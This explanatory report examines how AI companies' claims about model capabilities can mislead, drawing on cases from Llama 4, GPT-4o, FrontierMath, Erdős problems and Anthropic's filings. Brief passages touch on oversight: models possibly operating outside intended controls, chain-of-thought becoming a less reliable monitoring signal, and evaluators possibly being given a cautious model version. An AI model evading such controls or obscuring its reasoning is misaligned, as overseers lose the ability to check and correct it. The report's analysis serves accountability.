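# Accuracy and accountability of AI companies' public statements about what their models can do

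## What a capability statement is and when it misleads

A capability statement is any public claim by a company about what its AI model can or cannot do, including how well the company keeps it under control. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. It answers questions, writes software and, increasingly, carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. "Our model writes working software" and "our model cannot help anyone build a weapon" are both capability statements. Customers use such statements to choose products, investors use them to value companies, and governments consult them when deciding whether a new model needs restrictions, but few of these people can test the models themselves.

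A misleading capability statement can be an overstatement or an understatement. An overstatement claims more ability, reliability or safety than the evidence supports. One form is AI washing, which means exaggerating or inventing the use or power of AI in a product or business. An understatement is a statement, or a silence, that leaves people believing a model is less capable or less dangerous than the evidence shows.

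### Where companies speak, and to whom

A company usually launches a new model with a post on its website that includes a table comparing the model's test scores with those of rival models. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a paper for social scientists, describes these scores as hardly distinguishable from advertising in other industries, but adds that the leading models all work fairly well at many things. Companies also make statements in many other places, for different readers.

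| Channel | What it usually carries | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Headline claims and chosen examples | Journalists, customers, rival developers |
| Benchmark table | Scores beside those of older and rival models | Software buyers, researchers, journalists |
| Demonstration | One task, live or on video | The public, investors |
| System card | Test methods, results and risks | Researchers, safety institutes, regulators |
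| Executives' interviews and social media posts | Short claims and forecasts, seldom with methods | The press, the public, investors |
| Testimony | Answers to legislators, sometimes under oath | Legislators and officials |
| Advertisement | What the product will do for the buyer | Consumers and businesses |
| Filing with a regulator | A description of the business and its risks | Investors, securities regulators |

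Some of these channels seem more reliable than they are. A demonstration shows that something worked once, but not how many attempts it took. The regulator has not vouched for a filing, even though the filing looks official. A company files a Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states that no regulatory body has ruled on whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

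Companies also address several of these audiences at once. In September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) compared an announcement from each company. OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity functions. Anthropic told customers that its updated models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often. That figure is good news for a biologist whose ordinary questions often triggered the safeguards, but it doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through, which a government would want to know.

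### Benchmarks, elicitation, system cards and safety frameworks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. MMLU, a long-standing example, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that benchmark scores are inferences about ability, not direct measurements of it, even though every model answers the same questions. To interpret a score as ability, one must already have a theory of what being able to do the task consists in. A cruder problem is data contamination, in which a model has trained on the test questions and so scores too high.

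Elicitation means using prompts, tools, settings and effort to draw out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting the model to split a task into steps, giving it a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies criticise each other's work. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training would. A tester who skips them may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. For this reason, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

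A system card, also called a model card or model report, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Companies are not bound to a common format. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found that many of these reports do not explain how the company ran its tests or how it used the results to judge the danger. They proposed 28 reporting criteria for tests of chemical and biological abilities. They point out that a card could meet all 28 and still describe poor tests, because the criteria cover only the reporting.

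A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and for what it will do at each level of risk. Under most of these rules, the company will apply certain protections if a model has a certain capability. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Frameworks also lead to capability statements, because a company that places a model below a danger threshold is claiming that the model cannot do something. How reliable that claim is depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out what the model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to match its testing effort to the resources of the attackers it expects. The assessors gave the passage 75% and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those attackers had.

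### The four parts of a statement

A fictional company claims, "Larch 2 fixes 82% of software bugs, more than any other model." It gave the model 400 bug reports from public software projects, and the model fixed 328 of the bugs. The arithmetic is right, but whether the claim is accurate depends on the model version, the task, the test conditions, and the comparison with other models.

Several different models can share a product name such as "Larch 2". The company may have tested an early snapshot, a larger version or a variant tuned for the test, while customers get a cheaper model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model available to customers would have matched all the reported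 scores.

The sentence overstates the task most, because the company tested 400 reports but wrote "software bugs". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which happens to use the same figure, warns that an 82% score on a benchmark for AI agents does not mean that the agent has 82% of the intended ability, because nobody has adequately checked whether the grading captures that ability. Each further inference is harder to justify. A buyer might reason from the 400 reports to bugs in general, then to the buyer's own code, and finally to fewer hours of paid work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a score can support several limited conclusions without supporting an argument that chains them together. Academic papers also infer too much from scores. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) cite papers that praised facial recognition as nearly human-level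 or convenient, mostly on the basis of performance numbers, and contrast them with the false arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

The sentence doesn't describe the test conditions, such as how many attempts Larch 2 got at each bug or whether it could run the code. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's ability, without an account of how that ability was elicited, is only a claim about a test configuration. To show how small shortfalls compound, they consider nine separate settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance. The model then shows 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of what it could do. At 90% each, it shows about 39%. They acknowledge that treating the settings as independent is a simplification, since strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

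Test conditions matter most when they differ between the models being compared. In his July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the evaluation researcher Lawrence Chan examined OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU with a prompt that had it reason step by step. The rival models in the same chart were tested without that prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% under their conditions.

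The meaning of "more than any other model" depends on which models and versions were compared, and who tested them. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it reported 84.9% on a coding benchmark against 67% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure came from OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, and OpenAI had since released better versions. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan still judged, from using the models, that Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time, so Anthropic's conclusion was probably right even though the comparison was bad.

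Even a properly matched lead can be weak. Oh (2026), in *Position*, analysed ten public leaderboards and checked whether each top model's lead was large enough to matter, held across tasks, and survived the removal of a single dataset. In more than half of the comparisons, the lead failed at least one of these tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists what a fair comparison has to standardise, including the datasets, prompts, scoring and access conditions, but Larch 2's makers mention none of these.

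### Five faults

The most obvious fault is a false statement, as when Larch 2 fixed 290 bugs and the company reported 82% anyway. This seems to be uncommon. Chan, who is generally hard on company announcements, considers outright fraud rare and specific claims about benchmark scores almost always correct. That is an experienced reader's judgment, not a count, but it suggests checking for other problems first.

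Much more often, a misleading statement is true. Google announced its PaLM model as better than all publicly available models on many language tasks, and PaLM variants scored 69.6% on MMLU, compared with 65% for an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family. PaLM led in most subjects, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics. The OpenAI model also improved when prompted to reason in steps, while PaLM often got worse. Chan reports a general belief that the OpenAI model was better for most uses. Someone who relied on the accurate average scores to choose a model for programming would have chosen the worse one.

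An omission is harder to catch, because rereading the statement won't reveal it. OpenAI advertised its o3 model in late 2024 partly on its results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3 came out, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but outsiders lacked information that was relevant to how much weight they should give it.

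Another misleading kind of statement is a forecast presented as fact. "Larch 2 cuts your maintenance bill in half" reads like a report of results, but the product came out this morning and no customer has had time to compare bills. Forecasts do less harm when they are worded as forecasts. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote of future AI agents that "They will pay their own bills for the compute they run on", and Axios rightly reported this as a prediction. A reader may still want to know when it is supposed to come true and what would count against it. *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to state both, along with their assumptions, whenever they publish a trend or projection.

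Finally, a statement can be true when it is made and later become outdated. A claim that a model does something "more than any other model" may hold for only a few weeks. Statements that a model cannot do something are at least as prone to this, and Gringras and Salahshoor measured the effect in academic papers, which have the same problem as company statements. They collected 18,574 papers that tested language models and compared each model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The typical gap was about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening each year. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of the test. Around half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a weak result from an old model can be repeated for years as a limit of the technology. Nobody reran the tests on newer models,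 so the study does not show that those models would have passed.

### Too much and too little in one sentence

Overstating what a model can do causes different harm from understating it. A customer who buys a product whose capabilities were overstated usually finds out by using it. When a company understates a danger, the people who might have prepared for it, such as regulators or hospitals, have no similar way to find out until something goes wrong.

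A company can understate what its model can do even when it uses standard statistical methods. OpenAI once tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, dividing the work into five stages, and reported no statistically significant effect. It applied a correction meant for separate hypotheses, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that their combined results showed a significant benefit for participants with expertise. Both sides accept the data but disagree about whether the experiment tested one hypothesis or five.

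Some statements make both errors. For example, "Our safeguards contain the model" overstates the company's control and understates the danger. Checking it requires evidence of how often the safeguards hold under attack and of what the model could do if they failed. A company that tests only the safeguarded version has no evidence of the latter. McCaslin and colleagues note that such testing makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone got around the safeguards, and they recommend testing with and without the safeguards.

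By contrast, Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of models "operating outside of our intended controls" and of a possible decline in the company's ability to measure whether they behave as intended, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. These warnings concern what could happen and are not an admission that control has failed. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company seeking to go public, whereas the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger quite a lot in order to sound normal. Both could be right, because Nolan is comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz is comparing it with the danger as he sees it.

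### Wrong, careless or lying

A false capability statement can result from an honest mistake, carelessness or a lie. Suppose Larch 2 really fixed 290 bugs, not the number in its launch post. The grading program may have had an error that careful engineers missed. Nobody may have checked the grading, even though an engineer had asked for a check. Or the head of marketing may have known the true figure and published the other one. Readers are equally misinformed in each case, and they can rarely tell from the post alone which one happened. Chan cautions against assuming the worst, since measuring models is difficult and companies sometimes change them without announcing it.

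An honest mistake is a better defence against a charge of defrauding investors than against a charge of deceiving customers. In an investor fraud case, a court generally looks for scienter, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Advertising law depends more on substantiation, the evidence a company must already hold when it makes a factual claim. Vague praise such as "the most helpful assistant ever" may avoid liability under both as puffery, which courts do not treat as a statement of fact.

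## Why companies claim too much or too little

A company that knows its model is weaker than customers think can let them keep overestimating it, without lying, by publishing nothing. Economists first concluded, in 1981, that staying silent should fail, but they have since worked out when it should succeed.

### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who says nothing has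 an empty box. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the true number, even if no law requires it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which of several pieces of data to show. If showing them is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman shows everything.

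Some readers of AI announcements suspect that a missing result may mean a bad one. Chan noticed that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. Most readers don't know which benchmarks to look for, so they are less likely to notice when some are missing.

Ordinary users also seem to be poor at judging quality they can't see. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, let participants hand decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Participants with no information about the systems' quality used AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were, and they improved only slightly over the rounds. The experiment doesn't test Grossman's result directly, because no seller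 chose what to reveal, but it casts doubt on the result's assumption that buyers are shrewd.

### When disclosure has a cost

Publishing a result usually means paying for proper testing and verification, and rivals may learn from it. In the model in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, disclosure has a fixed cost, so a company may stay silent even when buyers are perfectly rational.

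Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay what they expect the quality to be, and that disclosure costs *c*. Companies above some threshold *t* disclose and those below it stay silent. The silent ones have qualities between 0 and *t*, so buyers pay them the average, *t*/2. A company exactly at the threshold gets *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't, and it must be indifferent between the two:

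*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 15, every company whose model is worth less than 30 stays silent, and buyers value all of those models at 15. A company whose model is worth 29 would net only 14 by disclosing, so it accepts 15. Buyers therefore undervalue its model and overvalue one worth 5. Once disclosure costs 50, no company discloses.

Silence is also safer when buyers aren't sure that the company has a result to hide. Smith presents a version of this idea from the accounting theorist Ronald Dye, in which a company with bad news can pass for one with no news. If there is an even chance that a company never ran the test, and disclosure is free, companies with results below about 41 on the same 0-to-100 scale stay silent. This seems to describe tests for dangerous abilities well, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company got a worrying result or never ran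 the test.

How much a disclosure hurts a company depends partly on what rivals can do with it. In Smith's account, news that a company has pulled ahead may discourage competitors, so the company is glad to publish it, while sharing news that would help competitors does it more harm. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI companies, found a pattern that roughly fits this account. The companies tended to publish test results for their main models but were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use the models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

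The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria and added companies, which may explain some of the fall. But Wan and colleagues also found that companies were withholding facts they had published before. Scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Such a large difference within one industry makes it unlikely that disclosure is just too expensive for the low scorers.

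### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman's result covers only claims that someone can verify. He sets aside the doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it isn't clear what "best" means. "Most capable" is equally unclear in "the world's most capable model." Economists call a claim cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that it reveals more when speaker and listener want similar things.

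In a standard version of their model, quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100, and the company wants buyers to rate its model 20 points above the truth. Buyers can then learn at most whether the quality is below or above 10. They assume the average of whichever range the company claims, which is 5 for the lower range and 55 for the higher one. A company with a model at exactly 10 would like a rating of 30, and both averages are 25 points away from that, so it is indifferent between the two claims. Every company with a better model makes the higher claim. If companies want 25 extra points or more, buyers learn nothing from their claims.

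A company can exaggerate most statements about what its models can do, but it risks a lawsuit or an embarrassing retest. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that in such conditions nearly every speaker exaggerates and listeners discount the claims to allow for it. Because listeners would discount a truthful claim too, and so think the model worse than it is, even a company that dislikes exaggerating has a reason to do it. Heavier penalties bring claims closer to the truth, but at the top of the scale, companies with quite different models all make the same claim because they can't make a higher one.

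Kartik's listeners know how much to mark down. A reader who takes an inflated claim literally is simply misled.

### Investors who want power and regulators who fear it

An AI company's public statements reach both investors, who would like to hear that a model is powerful, and regulators, who may restrict it if it is. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that this kind of conflict can make a public statement believable when the same statement made privately wouldn't be.

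In an invented example, a company with a weak model could gain 4 units from investors by passing it off as powerful, but would lose 7 through new restrictions from regulators. A company with a powerful model could save 6 in restrictions by calling it weak, but would lose 10 from investors. Neither gains overall by lying in public, so both audiences can believe a public announcement. In private meetings, the company with the weak model would lie to investors, and the company with the powerful model would lie to regulators.

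If the gain from fooling investors rises from 4 to 9, perhaps because a share sale is coming, the company with the weak model will call it powerful in public too, and neither audience can rely on the announcement. Farrell and Gibbons also describe cases in which a second audience makes an otherwise honest speaker less truthful. A firm that would be truthful with investors alone may slant its public statements to deter a potential rival.

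The speaker in this model makes only one claim, but an AI company can announce both that its model is extremely powerful and that its safeguards work. Investors like the first claim and regulators find the second reassuring, so the company has a motive to overstate both.

### How a misstatement gets made

A company can make a false statement without anyone having decided to mislead, because one group runs the tests, another writes the announcement, and executives talk about it afterwards. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the company as a single person who knows the truth.

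Models are hard to measure, especially a rival's. Chan points out that outsiders can lose access to the version they need for a comparison. A company's engineers also have much more practice getting the best out of their own model than out of a rival's, so even a comparison made in good faith is likely to favour their own.

A launch date makes careful checking less likely. Suppose that Larch 2, the fictional bug-fixing model, gets a disappointing score a few days before launch. The team suspects a fault in the grading program, finds one and corrects it. If the score had been surprisingly high, the team probably wouldn't have looked for a fault. The correction is honest, but correcting faults only after bad scores pushes the published numbers up.

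Choosing which results to publish has a similar effect. If Larch 2 and a rival model are equally good, and each is as likely as the other to lead on any one of ten benchmarks, Larch 2 has about a 95% chance of leading on at least three. Its makers could nearly always publish three benchmarks and show it ahead on all of them.

Qualifications get lost between the researchers and the communications staff. The researchers write that Larch 2 fixed 328 of 400 bug reports from public projects. A manager summarizes this as 82% on a bug-fixing benchmark, and the communications staff write in the launch post that Larch 2 "fixes 82% of software bugs". Each writer has only shortened the previous version, and the person who knew what the test covered may never see the final one. Kou and colleagues describe a related gap in academic research, where people commonly assume that promises about a method's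 benefits to society are not part of a machine-learning scientist's job. Experienced readers learn to ignore such promises, but later papers cite them as support.

Executives can skip even this process by posting on social media. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which was useful but different from solving them itself. Weil deleted the post. Someone who knew the website could have caught the error before Weil posted it.

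### Confidentiality and fear of liability

Companies have some good reasons to hold back details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) accepts that sharing internal test results helps outsiders verify a company's safety claims, but treats the security risks and extra work as real drawbacks. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured publishing general findings but sharing detailed accounts of how an attack might work only with trusted technical bodies, since these could help attackers.

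Companies can also benefit from confidentiality. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) warns that a company may want to be vague about which version of a model it submitted for testing, because it could then give evaluators a cautious version and customers a more useful one, and look good to both. But an exact description of the version might reveal trade secrets, so an outsider can't infer a bad motive from vagueness alone.

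A company can reduce this suspicion by promising outside testers that they may publish whatever they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looked for such a promise from 12 companies and gave all of them 0%, including Anthropic, which had the highest score for openness about test results in general.

A good coding score helps to sell a model, while a worrying result about its risks could expose the company to legal claims. A memo recording that a model helped testers plan an attack could become evidence in court if someone later carried one out. In the threshold model, this legal exposure raises the cost of disclosing risks but not the cost of publishing coding scores. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop suggested safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences when they report a risk early. Smith notes that the law can also encourage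 disclosure, because managers sometimes release bad news promptly for fear that investors will sue them over a delay.

### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

Several AI companies often talk about the dangers of AI, despite these reasons to keep quiet. Critics argue that they do so because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel named a version of this complaint "criti-hype". Kou and colleagues use the term for criticism that concentrates on the harms of AI that works too well, when AI systems still often fail at basic tasks. Vinsel was mainly complaining about critics who believed the companies' promises and worried about them. Later critics have directed the complaint at the companies themselves, Anthropic above all. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release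 because of its hacking ability, giving only selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Sceptics suggested that the model might not have been ready for sale, and that the announcement raised excitement ahead of a share offering.

One reply is that the warnings predate the products. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Since neither had a chatbot to sell at the time, this is good evidence that they meant what they wrote, but it is weaker evidence about why their companies' communications staff put a particular warning in a particular launch post today.

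Some employees have also repeated the warnings at a cost to themselves. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition that put his shares at risk. A departing employee would have little reason to risk so much money to keep repeating the warnings if they were just a sales pitch.

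Companies have also delayed models, which costs them revenue. A delay is therefore better evidence than a speech that a company believes its own warnings, though an unfinished product or a shortage of computing power can also cause delays. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model, citing fear of misuse, and many researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The fear looks exaggerated now, though it may well have been sincere.

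A company can believe a warning and also notice that it attracts customers, so we can't tell how much of the talk is marketing from evidence of sincerity alone. The company's disclosures are better evidence. A company using danger as advertising would publicise frightening abilities and hide embarrassing mistakes. Anthropic, however, has admitted to accidentally training on its models' written reasoning, which can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this, and the admission gives customers no reason to buy the product. A company using danger as advertising would also emphasise it when selling shares, yet Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played it down in its S-1. That is weaker evidence, because lawyers have their own reasons for the wording of a prospectus.

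A company's warnings about its models would look more like marketing if it told investors about a danger and then assured regulators that the same model needed no restrictions, or if it supported only rules that burdened its rivals. Internal messages about why it delayed a model would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them unless a lawsuit makes them public.

Checking whether a warning is accurate requires testing the model. Anthropic reported that Mythos succeeded in 72% of attempts to exploit a test version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded about 1% of the time. But Mythos's success rate fell to 4.4% when the testers removed two bugs it relied on, which developers have since fixed. The 72% figure received much more attention, and many people heard a broader warning than the results support.

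## Checking a claim that a model can do something

Much of the checking needs no access to the company's systems, only the launch post, its footnotes, the system card and whatever outsiders have published. These questions are easiest to take in order:

1. Which model did the company test, and with what settings?
2. Did it test rival models the same way?
3. Could the model have had the answers beforehand?
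4. How many versions did the company try before reporting one?
5. Is the lead larger than the margin of error?
6. Has anyone outside the company repeated the test?
7. Does the test resemble the use that the company is selling?

### The exact model and its settings

Meta launched its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised one of them, Maverick, for its performance relative to its price, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The 1417 belonged to the experimental version, which was a different model from the Maverick that anyone could download.

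Within days, LMArena said in a statement, reprinted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then tested the downloadable Maverick, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews. Meta said that it often experiments with variants and had optimised the customised one for conversation. It also denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*, a Meta vice president says early users saw uneven quality because cloud services had not yet set the models up properly. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using unreleased versions, tuned for specific tasks, to raise its scores. A careful reader could have suspected this on the first day from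 the word "experimental".

Changing a model's settings can affect its score as much as switching to a different model. In its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The foundation that created the benchmark measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model works with) and 63% with the standard one. Both figures are accurate, and even 63% was far ahead of any other publicly released model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). OpenAI did warn in the post that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", so someone using ChatGPT on its ordinary settings may get worse results.

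Saving a dated copy of the announcement helps because the figures in it may change. Forlini compared archived versions of the Astra announcement and found that the reported hallucination rate, roughly how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI also raised an older model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because customers couldn't buy the reasoning setting used to get the higher score. The company said that most scores vary by a few points with the model version and test run, and that it was trying to publish its best estimates. Some of the changes helped Anthropic's models, which fits that explanation better than a plan to make Astra look good.

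### Whether rivals had the same conditions

Footnotes sometimes show that the models in a benchmark table were not all given the same test, even though the table suggests they were. In 2024, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with an out-of-date GPT-4 and noted in a footnote that Microsoft researchers had got higher scores for GPT-4, perhaps by writing better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that the team had tested the newer GPT-4 Turbo, without special prompts.

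Comparing models under identical conditions can also mislead. Reasoning in steps helped OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model but often hurt Google's PaLM, so a comparison would tend to favour PaLM if both models answered immediately and GPT-3.5 if both reasoned first. Either comparison would be fair, but a buyer who plans to let the model reason should look for the second.

### Whether the answers were already available

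Epoch AI keeps most of the FrontierMath problems private to stop models from training on them. But OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, commissioned the 300 problems at its core, as Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions before it announced its o3 model's score, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI held back a separate set of problems. The score on that set is worth asking for, because a model that had memorised the other problems would do noticeably worse on it.

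A stronger safeguard is to use questions that nobody has answered. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant problems from his list of Erdős problems, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ended before then can't have learned a solution from that data.

In October 2025, OpenAI made a claim, later withdrawn, about Erdős problems that had already been solved. Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, had helped use GPT-5 to search the literature, and wrote that it had identified ten problems "listed as open", as they were on Bloom's website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts how Kevin Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune (2025). Asking GPT-5 where it found the solutions would have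 produced a list of published papers.

Within a year of the October 2025 embarrassment, similar claims had become true. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved five of Bloom's 68 problems. Readers who still cite the 2025 episode as evidence that AI only looks up old mathematics now understate what models can do.

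An answer that was never published is harder to trace. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

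*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. If so, the Copenhagen work didn't reach the agents by either route. But the reply doesn't address Mestre's main suspicion, which is about human guidance. The agents' instructions and search logs would be better evidence, and an outside team could give the same instructions to new agents to see whether they find the enzymes again. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so the comparison with CRISPR could not yet be a claim about their usefulness.

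### How many versions the company tried

If a company tests many versions of a model and reports only the best score, part of that score is luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena over three months, shortly before the Llama 4 launch. Google tested ten in the same period, and one small startup tested one.

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Their scores will still differ, because different visitors vote on each one. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. On average, the highest of two such scores is about 0.6 standard errors too high, and the highest of ten is about 1.5 too high. With 27 versions, the company would gain about 2 standard errors on average just by picking the highest score.

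Singh and colleagues measured this kind of variation by entering the same model twice without telling LMArena. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high by chance. On LMArena's scale, a 20-point lead means voters prefer the leader about 53% of the time. That is a small advantage in quality, but it can move a model up several places.

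LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of the two scores overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. This is true, but noise is what makes the best of several scores higher than a single score would tend to be. LMArena's better argument is that the gain is small. It estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. That would imply a standard error of about 5 points, half that in the experiment, as expected with roughly four times as many votes.

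*The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives much larger estimates from a simulation, but they conflict, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. The margins from the real experiment are safer to rely on. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of the research team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

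Trying many versions and releasing the best is ordinary engineering, and some of Meta's 27 versions were probably better than others. Scoring the chosen version again on new questions or votes corrects for having picked the highest scorer. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena said it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release.

### Whether the lead exceeds the margin of error

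For a test in which each task ends in success or failure, the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model succeeds on 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 3 points, because chance affects both scores. If one model scores 72% and the other 70%, the lead is about two-thirds of a standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. A lead of around 6 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

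A company can narrow the margin of error when comparing two models by publishing each model's result on every task, because both models usually attempt the same tasks. Suppose their results differ on only 50 of the 500 tasks, and one model succeeds on 30 of these and the other on 20. The standard error of the 2-point lead is then √50/500, or 1.4 points. The lead is better supported than it would be by the overall scores alone, but luck could still easily explain it.

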